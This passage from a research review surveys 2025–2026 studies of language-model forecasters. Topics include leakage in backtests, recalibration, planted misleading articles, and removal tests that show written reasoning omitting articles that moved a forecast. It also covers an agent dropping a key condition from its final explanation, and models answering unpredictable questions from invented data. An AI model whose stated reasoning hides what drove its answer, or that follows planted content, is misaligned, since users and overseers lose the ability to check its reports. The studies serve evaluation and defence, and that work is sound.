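| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a database of missile tests that was first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article whose text was fine, but the website showed a link beside it to news of a launch in December 2023. Other pages had false dates. One gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer, since a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 that lists no war shows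 that there wasn't one.

El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with an average of 74 clean pages per question, and 0.108 with about five leaky pages. They chose these questions because the answers had leaked, so the effect on an ordinary test would be smaller.

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest measurement. Four models answered 300 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions that resolved between March and September 2026. Without search, they scored 41 to 45 out of 100. With search results that had passed both a date filter and a second model's check of their content, they scored 56 to 61. With the date filter alone, they scored 13 to 16 points higher still. That increase is larger than the 11-point gap between the best and worst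 of the 27 model configurations in the main test, so relying on the date filter alone could easily change a ranking.

Not all of this increase came from leaks. The content check removed more than half of the results, including legitimate ones such as published schedules. The gain from properly filtered pages contrasts with El Lahib and colleagues' result. This is probably because Ma and colleagues allowed searches up to the day before the outcome, when more relevant news was available.

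Content checks catch most leaks. A human-verified audit by Ma and colleagues found later facts in 1.37% of the results that passed. Murphy's filter did about as well, with 1.5%. But those results were spread over 14 of the 76 questions that used web search, so a small share of leaky pages can affect a much larger share of questions.

A backtest can leak later information even when no page the system reads contains it. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and the city's Institute of Virology appeared prominently, apparently because the search engine's ranking reflected what became important later. The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A system that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can infer that she did not, because otherwise the question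 would stay open until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had this flaw, and at least 10% in another.

Like ForecastBench, *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) avoids leaks by asking only open questions, in this case about economic statistics before their official release. A system can still copy a price or rely on a base rate.

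### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm, designed around high-quality search. Ten agents research the question separately, choosing each search based on what the last one found, and each writes its reasoning and a probability. A supervisor model reads all ten responses, identifies disagreements, such as two different base rates, and searches again to settle them. The supervisor's answer replaces the average of the ten probabilities only if the supervisor is highly confident. A formula then moves the result further from 50%.

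On 498 ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110 (lower is better), a difference that was not statistically significant. On 1,610 harder questions from busy prediction markets, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price 0.1106. A weighted average of the system's forecasts and the market price scored 0.106, so the forecasts contained some information that the price lacked.

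Alur and colleagues also tested search and market prices separately on the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from markets. They blocked the main prediction-market websites so the system could not look up the price.

| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Without the market price | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| With the market price | 0.103 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096, slightly better than the model did when it received the price and did no research. Search improved the model's score more than the price did, but even with neither, the model scored far better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. On the 64 live markets from August 2025 that closed within days, however, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, much worse than always answering 50%. The sample is small, but the difference is large. It suggests that a model can do respectably without sources on one set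 of questions and fail badly on another.

A simpler version of the system, with gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model, scored 0.1076 on the harder market questions, which would have beaten the market price. But the team found that 17% of its searches had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions, and called the score "a mirage". For the main system, the team estimates that 1.65% of search results leaked. Replacing the main system's forecast with 50% on every question with five or more suspicious results changed its score only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

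### Recalibration

The formula at the end of the AIA Forecaster corrects a habit that Alur and colleagues observed in language models, which often say 60% when 85% would be right. It is a form of *Platt scaling*, a standard method of statistical recalibration:

$$q = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

Here *p* is the original probability and *q* is the corrected one. If *a* is greater than 1, the formula pushes probabilities away from 50%. Alur and colleagues set *a* to $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work.

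A forecast of 70% has odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.73 gives odds of 4.34, which is a probability of 4.34/5.34, or 81%. The squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.035 if the event happens and rises from 0.49 to 0.66 if it does not.

Alur and colleagues conclude that recalibration helps only when the initial judgment is on the right side of 50%, so better evidence and reasoning have to come first. This is true for a single forecast. The formula turns 40% into 33%, which makes the error larger if the event happens. Over many forecasts, recalibration helps only if the system is also too cautious on average. Moving forecasts from 70% to 81% improves the Brier score only if those events happen more often than the midpoint of the two forecasts, about 76%.

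The correction improved the AIA Forecaster's score on ForecastBench from 0.1140 to 0.1076. When the team estimated *a* from a different set of questions, the score improved only to 0.1104, and Murphy found no clear gain for a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correction is small, but it affects the headline comparison with superforecasters. With the supervisor but without the formula, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1125, slightly behind the superforecasters instead of slightly ahead. Alur and colleagues report that the AIA Forecaster stays ahead when they apply the same correction to the superforecasters' predictions.

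Recalibration doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so it adds no discrimination, and it adds no evidence. If a system gives the malaria vaccine a 70% chance and cites Okafor and Lind, the formula raises the chance to 81% and the citation stays the same. A reader may take the higher number as a sign of stronger evidence, although nobody has looked at the trial again.

Alur and colleagues' advice to put evidence first is sound, but they judge a search mainly by how much it improves the Brier score. By that measure, a page that accurately hints at the outcome counts as good evidence even if the system never cites it and justifies its forecast with an irrelevant study.

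### Does an accurate forecaster need sound evidence?

One could object that the quality of the evidence doesn't matter to someone who just wants an accurate probability. If a system has forecast well on hundreds of open questions, its next forecast deserves trust even if its stated reasons are poor. People trust a good weather forecast without examining the model behind it, and a forecaster who copies a well-informed market may do better than one who studies every source.

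For questions that resolve soon, this is largely right. New outcomes arrive every week, so users can keep checking the record and will eventually notice if the system stops working. But the record has to come from questions that were still open when the forecasts were made, because a backtest score that depends on leaks or memory is no evidence of how accurate the next forecast will be.

A system that forecasts long-range outcomes, such as malaria deaths in 2040, will not have a record on such questions for many years. Backtesting can't supply one, since a fair ten-year backtest would need a model trained only on text that is at least ten years old. The user could extrapolate from the system's record on shorter questions, but that record may depend on recent news and active markets, which offer little help with 2040. Alur and colleagues warn that access to market prices can hide differences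 in ability that matter where no market exists. The user therefore has to examine the evidence behind the forecast.

A forecasting record can also stop being informative when conditions change. If a new law makes vaccine approval harder, a system that relies on the regulator's past approval rate will overestimate the chance of approval, and this error won't show in its old scores. Xu and colleagues list calibration under such changes among the field's unsolved problems. Sound evidence goes out of date too, but readers who know that the forecast depends on approvals under the old law can discount it at once. They can't do this if the system hides that dependence by citing an unrelated trial.

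Even a long forecasting record may depend on one lucky guess. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system in 2024 that treats one outcome of the US presidential election as certain and bases all its forecasts for 2025 on that outcome. If the guess is right, the system may top the rankings, ahead of a better-calibrated one that allowed for both outcomes. They have no proof that current systems behave this way, but they recommend testing systems over several separate periods.

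The objection is weakest when people use the evidence for something other than the forecast. Suppose the charity uses the 60% reduction in severe malaria from its forecast to plan hospital beds in a district with 1,000 severe cases a year. It would prepare for 400 cases. If the vaccine actually reduces severe cases by 16%, there will be 840, even though the forecast that the regulator would approve the vaccine was correct.

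## Forecasts whose written reasoning omits what moved them

Removing the Okafor and Lind trial from the input would show whether it influenced the 80% forecast. Sarfati and colleagues ran this kind of test on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a forecasting model with about 8 billion parameters trained by the company Eternis. They also added a misleading article to see whether the model would adopt its claims and whether the model's reasoning would mention the article. Silico, an AI research agent from the company Goodfire, carried out the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed the designs and results.

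The questions have short written answers, such as the name of the court that will hold a hearing. Most prompts include passages from five news articles. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right. The model depends heavily on the articles. It was right 86–94% of the time when they contained the correct answer, and 26–33% of the time otherwise.

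### Removing one article at a time

The removal test used 354 questions that came with at least one article. For each article, the team made a copy of the prompt with only that article removed. They ran the original and each copy three times and averaged the stated probabilities for each prompt. An article's effect on the forecast is the difference between the original prompt's average and the average without that article.

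Measuring the effect on the reasoning is harder, because the model words its reasoning differently on every run, even when the prompt stays the same. The team therefore compared the three original texts with one another to see how much they varied by chance, and then compared them with the texts written without the article. Their similarity score averages two measures, one of shared words and one of shared sequences of characters:

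$$\text{reasoning change} = \text{similarity}(\text{original},\,\text{original}) - \text{similarity}(\text{original},\,\text{article removed})$$

Suppose the original texts score 0.50 against one another. If they score 0.42 against the texts written without the article, the reasoning change is 0.08. If they score 0.50 or higher, removing the article altered the text no more than running the same prompt again would.

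Faithful reasoning should change most when the forecast changes most. Across 1,303 article removals, the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.215, where 1 means they rank in exactly the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. In 460 cases, removing an article moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning did not change, so a reader comparing the two explanations could not tell why the forecast moved.

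### How firm the 23% is

Similarity of wording is a crude measure of similarity of argument. Replacing "likely" with "unlikely" reverses a conclusion but barely affects the score, so the reasoning in some of the 107 cases may have changed. The method can also count a change where there was none, because it treats every result above zero as a change. If removing an article has no effect on the text, the result will be above zero about as often as below it by chance.

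Some of the 460 shifts in the forecast may also be due to chance, in which case there was no influence for the reasoning to omit. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran a forecaster built on another small model twice on the same questions, and its probabilities differed by 6 points on average. Their set-up was different, but the 5-point cut-off used by Sarfati and colleagues looks low in comparison. Sarfati and colleagues corrected for chance variation in the text but not in the forecast.

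The test can also miss an article's influence. If two articles report the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, even though the forecast depends on that fact. The stated probability applies to whatever answer the model gives, so if the model switched its answer from one court to another but still gave 40%, the test would count no change.

The 23% is therefore a rough figure, and it comes from one small model. The low correlation is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a cut-off, although noise in either measurement would also lower it. Together, the two results are good reason not to treat the written reasoning as a record of which articles mattered, but they don't establish how often it fails.

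### Planting a misleading article

For the planting test, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions. It also judged whether the forecaster's reasoning cited the article and whether that reasoning accepted or rejected it.

| | Forecast followed the article | Forecast resisted it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the article | 81.2% | 14.7% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 2.5% | 1.6% |

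The model followed the misleading article and cited it in more than four out of five cases. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 12 questions. That count slightly understates the omissions, because the team ran each question three times and counted the article as mentioned if any of the three texts cited it. Of the individual runs that followed the article, 3.8% did not mention it.

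Suppose someone plants a false news story that the regulator has already approved the malaria vaccine, and the model's forecast rises to 97% as a result. If the explanation cites the story, the model has judged its evidence badly but reported it honestly, and the charity can look up the story, find that it is false and discard the forecast. If the explanation cites only the Okafor and Lind trial, the charity has no reason to look for the story. Honest reporting helps only if the charity reads the explanation and checks it.

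The 23% and the 2.5% have different denominators, as Sarfati and colleagues warn, so they do not show that the model hides real evidence and discloses fake evidence. The 2.5% is a share of all 489 questions, including those on which the model resisted the article. Among the questions where it followed the article, the silent share is 2.9%, but this is still a share of questions, while the 23% is a share of removed articles. The tests also measure disclosure differently. In one, a judge looks for a mention, and the other relies on similarity of wording. A real difference would not be surprising, since an article written to settle the question is harder to leave out of an explanation than one of five ordinary news reports.

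### Planting tests on other forecasters

Any relevant article can move a forecast, so a test that plants articles needs a control. Lu and Zhang gave 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench to forecasters built on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A single misleading article moved 56% of the forecasts that had disagreed with it to the other side of 50%. Five articles arguing for Yes moved 74% of No forecasts to Yes, but five neutral articles on the same subject moved 30%, so the misleading content accounts for about 44 percentage points.

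The claimed publisher made no difference. The average shift was between 21 and 22 points whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure website.

Lu and Zhang also compared two versions of one forecaster. The second was told to consider base rates and discount speculation, and it kept only the articles it rated most relevant. It did better on ordinary tests, with an ECE of 0.242 instead of 0.343 and a Brier score of 0.184 instead of 0.250. But misleading articles moved its forecasts more, by 22 points instead of 18 after subtracting the effect of neutral articles, so an evaluator who looked only at ordinary test scores would have chosen the forecaster that was easier to mislead. The planted articles were so closely on topic that they passed the stricter filter more easily than genuine news. They made up 3.7 of the 5 articles the second version kept, compared with 4.1 of 10 in the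 first.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, found much the same beyond small models, in five newer ones including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They placed one invented news report ahead of the genuine articles. The report reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had pointed the other way and 74% of such forecasts on prediction-market questions. Rerunning the stock questions without the report reversed 17%. A genuine article in the same position had about a third of the effect of an invented one.

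The newer models' explanations disclosed the influence of planted articles just as openly. In forecasts based on a single search, 95% of the explanations gave the invented event as the reason, and only 6% questioned whether it had happened. This extends the finding about planted articles to larger models, but not the finding from the removal test, which covers genuine sources.

Telling the models to be more suspicious would not easily fix their judgment. When Zhang and Stadie showed them each article separately and asked whether it was fabricated, the models labeled 98% of the invented reports as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. A model cannot confirm an event that happened after its training ended, so it has trouble telling real news from invented news.

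Even when a model's explanation mentions a problem with the evidence, its forecast may not reflect it. Zhang and Stadie gave models two invented reports that contradicted each other. The models mentioned the conflict in 83% of their explanations, but none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction of the forecast. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt the AIA Forecaster from its published description. In 29% of runs, its supervisor wrote that the event was supported by only one report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor was confident enough to override the average of the agents' forecasts in only 10 of 300 runs.

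Average accuracy hid all of this. On the stock questions, the models predicted the direction correctly about as often with the invented report as without it:

| | Correct without the report | Correct with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the report's direction proved wrong | 50% | 15% |
| Questions where it proved right | 46% | 86% |
| All questions | 48% | 52% |

The invented reports pointed in the right direction about half the time, so the gains and losses cancelled out. The forecasts now mostly repeated a stranger's guesses, but anyone monitoring only the bottom row would have seen nothing wrong.

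### Reading confidence from inside the model

If the written reasoning is unreliable, researchers could instead examine the computation that produced it. Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small separate program that learns to predict something from these numbers without changing the model. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the forecaster's answer would turn out to be right. The best probe used activations from layer 21 of 36, taken near the end of the reasoning.

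| | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| AUROC | 0.756 | 0.758 |

When the model stated a confidence above 50%, that confidence was too high. It was right 70% of the time when it stated about 93%, and only 44% of the time when it stated about 75%. The probe corrected most of this. Its advantage was smaller on news and sports questions from other sources, where its ECE was 0.140 on one set and 0.064 on the other, compared with 0.178 and 0.089 for stated confidence. Probes also beat stated confidence on two larger models that Eternis had not trained. On one, GLM-4.7-Flash, the ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.054.

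But the probe had an advantage in this comparison, because it learned from past answers that the team had already marked right or wrong, while the stated confidence had no such correction. The AUROC is almost the same for both, so the probe is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and ordinary recalibration might achieve much of the same gain. It did so in a separate test on mathematics problems, using a model already trained to state calibrated confidence. Recalibrating that confidence gave an ECE of 0.125, against 0.143 for the probe.

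The probe roughly halved the forecaster's calibration error without changing its answers, articles or reasoning, so any answer that relied on a planted article before still did.

Probes can give some information about evidence when researchers combine them with a removal test. Sarfati and colleagues ran a second probe on 1,792 pairs of original and altered prompts from their two experiments. Changes in the probe's reading had a rank correlation of 0.565 with changes in the stated probability, compared with 0.215 for changes in the text. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, the probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

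Calling the probe a "lie detector" overstates what it does. It estimates whether the answer is right, and a change in that estimate does not identify which article caused it. Someone has to remove the article to find that out, and the stated probability then shows the shift too. The 78.5% also does not rule out chance variation. The probe reads activations from the reasoning itself, so a run that happens to be more confident could raise both the probe's estimate and the stated probability. Still, in those cases the probe detected a change in the model that the similarity score missed. Outside users of most commercial models cannot run this check because they cannot access the activations.

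### Answers fixed before the reasoning starts

One possible reason the text is a poor guide is that the model's answer is often fixed before it writes the text. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on a larger model in the same family, Eternis-Forecaster 32B. They inserted an empty reasoning section after the prompt to make the model answer immediately, then compared that answer with the one it gave most often when free to reason.

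The immediate answer and the answer given after reasoning matched on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two other sets. Stated confidence hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two conditions on the main set. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time.

The articles were already in the prompt, so the model could have used them even if it settled on an answer before writing its reasoning. It may then have explained accurately how the articles led to that answer. The result means that the written steps were usually unnecessary for reaching the answer, and an unnecessary step can be wrong or incomplete without affecting the answer.

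Asking the model for longer reasoning, a common remedy, may give the reader more to check, but on these questions it would rarely have changed the answer.

### Do forecasters update enough on new information?

The planting tests suggest that models react too strongly to a single article. EvolveCast, a test from *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026), suggests that they react too weakly to news. It matches 203 Metaculus questions with news that appeared while they were open, for a total of 1,613 pairs. Each model forecasts once without the news and once with it. Yuan and colleagues then compare the change in the model's forecast with the change in the human crowd's forecast over the same period. If the crowd moves from 55% to 70% and the model moves from 55% to 60%, the model has updated in the right direction but by too little.

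They compare against the crowd because the outcome is a poor guide to how much one piece of news should have mattered. If the news justified a forecast of 60%, jumping to 100% was a mistake even if the event later happened.

The six models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, matched the crowd on whether to raise, lower or keep a forecast only 22–35% of the time. Choosing among the three at random would match 33% of the time. The models' updates were often too small and sometimes in the wrong direction, and providing the whole sequence of news instead of the latest item did not reliably help. Models did better when asked directly which way the news should move the forecast. The best one then matched the crowd 49% of the time, compared with 34% when Yuan and colleagues calculated the direction from its two probabilities. It often gave the direction the news implied without adjusting its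 probability to match.

The crowd is an imperfect standard because it may react late, or to something other than the article in the pair. Software selected the articles by comparing them with a forecaster's comment, and a manual check of 20 pairs found that 90% were relevant. The models also gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a change of a few percentage points.

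EvolveCast finds that forecasts move too little, while the planting tests find that they move too much. Model size can't explain the difference, since Lu and Zhang's forecasters were about as small. The articles probably explain it. A planted article makes a nearly decisive claim about the exact question, whereas a typical headline bears on it only a little. Models seem to follow text that appears to settle the question, and to have trouble judging how much weight to give weaker evidence.

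More recent results are better. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models forecast 230 events from spring 2026, each at several dates, with access only to news available at the time. With research tools, the average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Most questions had more than two possible outcomes, so these scores run higher than those for yes-or-no questions. Scores improved most where the models recorded the most new evidence, and did not improve without tools. So the models did use the news, although all of them still did worse than the market. They started afresh at each date in this comparison, so it gives little evidence about how well they revise an earlier forecast.

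### The New York turnout forecast

A forecast can also contradict its own explanation. One example comes from a benchmark that Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. In October 2025, would more than 1.3 million people vote in New York City's mayoral election? FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, a post from May 2026, recounts how an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 approached the question. It found that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters:

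$$1.1\text{ million} \times 1.22 = 1.34\text{ million}$$

That is above the threshold. The agent then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a probability of 25%. More than 2 million people voted.

The agent had some reason for doubt, because a ratio of 1.18 would have put turnout at the threshold. The calculation therefore supported a forecast of about 60%, not near certainty. But an unstable ratio could as easily be higher as lower, so doubt about it was a reason to move towards 50%, not past it to 25%. The actual ratio was over 1.8, and the forecast's squared error was 0.56, compared with 0.16 for a forecast of 60%. A reader who looked only at the forecast would have missed the better evidence in the explanation.

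FutureSearch found similar retreats in a few other forecasts. When asked whether the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, the agent identified the way this later happened and cited a precedent, but put the probability at 8%.

These cases come from an audit in which expert forecasters reviewed 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, chosen for their errors or because a stronger system had done much better. They found serious reasoning errors in 24. One of several types of error was retreating from a good forecast to a more cautious one. Caution may have improved other forecasts that nobody reviewed. A larger gap, which Liptay and colleagues acknowledge, is that the audit, by selecting poor forecasts, left out questions where the agent was right for the wrong reason.

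The audit also found an omission of the kind that removal tests are meant to detect. The agent gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university lecturers would begin a new national strike, but no qualifying strike took place. The agent had relied on their union president's statement that the next phase would be "total". At the same press conference, the president had said that the union would first meet to decide. The agent's research notes included this condition, but its final explanation left it out, so only someone who read the trajectory could have noticed the omission.

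Some evaluators directly score how well a forecast's explanation matches its number. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a language model rates whether each probability follows from the reasoning before it, and the ratings differ substantially between forecasters. The turnout forecast would probably get a low rating, but an explanation written to fit a number that the forecaster had reached in some other way would get a high one, because the two would match.

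Another approach is to calculate the number from the explanation. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, require an agent to record a base probability and then a multiplier for each further piece of evidence. Software converts the base probability to odds, $o_0$, and applies the multipliers:

$$o = o_0 \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

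Compared with an ordinary search agent, this improved GPT-5.4's Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on Polymarket questions and from 0.103 to 0.087 on Kalshi questions.

Suppose the turnout calculation had given a base probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5. To lower the forecast to 25%, or odds of 0.33, the agent would have had to record a multiplier of 0.22 and justify it. "Unstable across cycles" would hardly be enough, since instability alone doesn't favour low turnout. The method makes an unexplained move away from the base probability visible, but the model still chooses the multipliers and could start from an invented turnout ratio.

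## Invented data and the decision to give a forecast

The forecasters in the removal and planting tests had to give an answer. In ordinary use, a system can often search for more information instead, or reply that nobody can know yet. The evidence in its input may affect whether it gives a forecast, as well as the probability it states. Forecasting scores don't measure that decision, because a declined question has no probability to score.

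*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) measured how evidence affects the decision to give a forecast, using questions that nobody can answer reliably. Newer models have replaced several of the 12 it tested since the paper came out in August.

### Share prices in ten days

The main test has 40 questions about whether a share's price will be higher in ten trading days. Price movements over ten days are close to random, and Aggarwal balanced the set so that the price rose in half the cases. All the dates fall after the models' training cutoffs, so the training data could not have included the outcomes.

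The prompt gives the model the role of an analyst's assistant with a client waiting. The model can answer with a probability, search the web for information available up to that day, or decline. Declining means telling the client that "no tool or analysis can reliably resolve" the question, and Aggarwal treats this as the correct choice. The question stays the same while the evidence changes:

| What the model saw | How often it answered |
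|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The full panel lists measures that traders use, including moving averages, trading volume, a label for the state of the market, and the relative strength index (RSI), which compares recent gains with recent losses. A panel of the same length about another asset had no such effect, so the models were not simply responding to the amount of text.

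Most answers were cautious. Only 7.5% of decisions with the full panel were answers at least 15 points from 50%, so about six in seven answers fell between 35% and 65%. Aggarwal counts even a reply of exactly 50% as an answer, although it is a sensible forecast for a coin toss. A client who hears "55%" is not badly misled about the odds, but may believe the number came from an analysis of the indicators.

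The effect also depends on the prompt. In pilot runs, describing 50 as a coin flip or offering an "unknowable" option suppressed it, and Aggarwal left such wording out of the main test. The 54.0% therefore applies to prompts that don't hint at the safe reply.

Models also answered more often when given more evidence in three other subjects. For cryptocurrency prices 30 days ahead, the answer rate rose from 9.4% with the question alone to 34.7% with a panel, and for sports fixtures it rose from 4.2% to 36.8%. The rise was largest for rain ten days ahead, from 9.1% to 55.7%, but this is the weakest of the tests because the weather panel included a rain probability from real forecasting models, which have some skill at that range. An AI model that read "24%" and answered 24% may have been forecasting correctly.

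### Inventing the numbers

A real panel might contain a little useful information, so Aggarwal ran another test, on 24 events with 12 models, to separate the effect of that information from the effect of the panel's appearance. In one version of the panel, Aggarwal replaced six indicators with the same asset's values from an earlier date. In another, Aggarwal also replaced the prices, the percentage change and the market label, and kept all the figures consistent with one another, so that only the asset's name was true and the model had no way to notice the changes.

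| Panel | How often the models answered |
|---|---|
| Thin panel, real data | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real data | 37.6% |
| Full panel, six indicators invented | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every number invented | 36.8% |

The real and fully invented panels differed by 0.8 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.5 points fewer answers to 2.7 points more. Aggarwal calls the two equivalent because the interval lies within 5 points of zero. According to an appendix, the 5-point margin was chosen after the first fabrication result was known, so the interval is a better guide than the claim of equivalence.

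The paper sometimes mistakenly describes the 24.5% as the rate with "no panel". According to its methods section and appendix, the thin panel contained real values for the price, its seven-day change, the RSI and the volume ratio. The rise of 12 or 13 points is therefore the effect of lengthening the panel, and this test did not include the question alone. A smaller test, with seven models and 16 cryptocurrency events, did include it. The models answered 0% of the time with no indicators, 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven. The mislabelling doesn't affect the comparison of real and invented data, since both of those panels were full.

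An invented panel is a subtler kind of bad evidence than the news reports that Zhang and Stadie planted, because an RSI value, whether real or invented, is almost no help in predicting the price in ten days.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Three Claude models answered 1.4% of the time with the thin panel and 40.3% with either the real or the fully invented one, accounting for about three quarters of the overall rise. Four models never answered with the thin panel, the real one or the one with six invented indicators. Three others, two from OpenAI and one from Google, answered at least 88% of the time with every panel. The choice of panel had only a weak effect on the remaining two. One of the four that never answered, Qwen3.7-plus, gave unreadable output on 75% of its questions, which Aggarwal counted as not answering.

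Even the Claude results varied with the questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered none of the thin-panel questions in this test but 86% of the questions in a separate set on cryptocurrency, sports and weather, where the panels were about as short. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 46% of the questions in this test when given the full real panel, but none in the other set. Anyone who wants to know how a particular model behaves would have to test it on their own kind of question.

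### Questions that the panel does answer

A model that declines every question would score perfectly on a set of unpredictable ones. Aggarwal therefore added answerable questions about the same cryptocurrency, sports and weather panels, such as whether the 14-day RSI was above 42.6. The 12 models declined none of these and made one error in 859 answers. This shows that they could read the panels and that a general reluctance to answer does not explain why they declined other questions.

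The two kinds of question combine into one score, known as Youden's *J*:

$$J = P(\text{decline} \mid \text{unpredictable}) - P(\text{decline} \mid \text{answerable})$$

A model scores 0 if it always declines (1 − 1) or always answers (0 − 0). GPT-5.4 and its smaller version scored 0 because they answered everything, even though they were right on every answerable question. Grok 4.3 had the best score, 0.88.

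Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, use pairs of tasks in which a small change makes the right action wrong, for example by leaving out a detail the agent needs. An agent gets credit only if it acts on the original task and holds back on the changed one. Always acting and always refusing both score zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts at random with probability *q* gets both right with probability

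$$q(1-q) \leq \tfrac{1}{4}$$

so it can't expect more than 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

A score that pools unpredictable and answerable questions depends on how many there are of each. Aggarwal had planned to judge a training experiment by the share of right actions minus the share of wrong ones, with a target of 42 points. The test set turned out to have 216 unpredictable questions and 72 answerable ones. A system that declined every question, using no judgment, would have been right on 75% of them and wrong on 25%, giving it a passing score of 50. Aggarwal dropped the measure. *DeclineCraft* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting separate rates for its 300 unanswerable questions and its 700 answerable ones.

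Aggarwal's control questions have a flaw that *J* does not reveal. Every unpredictable question contains the word "will" and no answerable question does, so a program that declines every question containing "will" gets a perfect *J* of 1. The 12 models weren't following that rule, since they answered many questions with "will" in them, but a model trained to decline might learn it.

The controls are also much easier than forecasting. A model that correctly reads a number off a panel can interpret the panel, but it may still be unable to tell predictable future events from unpredictable ones.

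### What a check of the averages would have found

With the full real panel, the models gave 257 probabilities on the 40 share-price questions. The probabilities averaged 49.1%, and the price rose in 50.6% of cases. An auditor who compared only these two figures would have approved the forecasts.

But the Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.250 of a constant 50% forecast. The AUROC was 0.346, so the models usually gave a higher probability of a rise to prices that fell than to prices that rose. Errors in opposite directions explain why the average looked fine. The table takes the middle of each range as the average forecast:

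| Stated probability of a rise | Forecasts | Average forecast | Price rose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45% | 96 | 40% | 66.7% | 26.7 points |
| 55–65% | 85 | 60% | 35.3% | 24.7 points |
| Both groups together | 181 | 49.4% | 51.9% | 2.5 points |

The same cancellation probably explains why the ECE was 0.079 with five bins but 0.211 with ten and 0.208 with fifteen. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives a simple example. Suppose half the forecasts in a bin are 35%, the other half are 65%, and each event has a 50% chance. The average forecast matches the observed frequency, so the bin's error is zero, although every forecast is 15 points off.

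Five equal bins group all forecasts between 40% and 60%, so many of Aggarwal's forecasts on either side of 50% cancel out. Ten equal bins separate them at 50%. An analyst could therefore report good or bad calibration from the same forecasts by choosing the number of bins.

Language models make this problem worse because they tend to state a few round numbers, so moving a bin boundary past one of those numbers shifts many forecasts into another bin. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's ECE on a multiple-choice test changed by up to 13% between 10 and 20 bins. Aggarwal's ECE changed far more, by a factor of 2.7. In both cases, the forecasts were identical.

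To avoid bins, Aggarwal compares the Brier score with that of a constant base-rate forecast and uses a bin-free version of the Murphy decomposition. The decomposition gives a miscalibration term of 0.039 and a resolution term of only 0.008.

The AUROC of 0.346 looks worse than it probably is. If these prices were unpredictable, the expected AUROC would be 0.5, and a value reliably below that would let someone profit by betting against the models. The models mostly followed recent price trends, which may have reversed during the test period. The paper's 95% interval of 0.280 to 0.413 is about as narrow as 257 independent answers would give, but the answers cover only 40 cases, and the models agreed with one another 90% of the time. With 40 independent answers, the standard error would be about 0.09, which puts 0.346 less than two standard errors from 0.5. The results are good evidence that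 the probabilities were useless, but weaker evidence that they pointed the wrong way.

All these scores come from answers to real panels, so they don't measure the harm done by invented data. They still matter for fabrication because the models answered just as readily when the numbers were false, and a check that misses worthless forecasts made with real data would also miss those made with invented data.

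### Finding patterns in noise

No independent replication of the fabrication test appears to have been published by early December 2026. Aggarwal repeated part of it on 48 new events with seven models. The models' answer rate was 2.6 points higher for panels with invented indicators than for real ones, with a 90% interval from −0.7 to 5.9 points. This supports the original result, but it comes from the same researcher.

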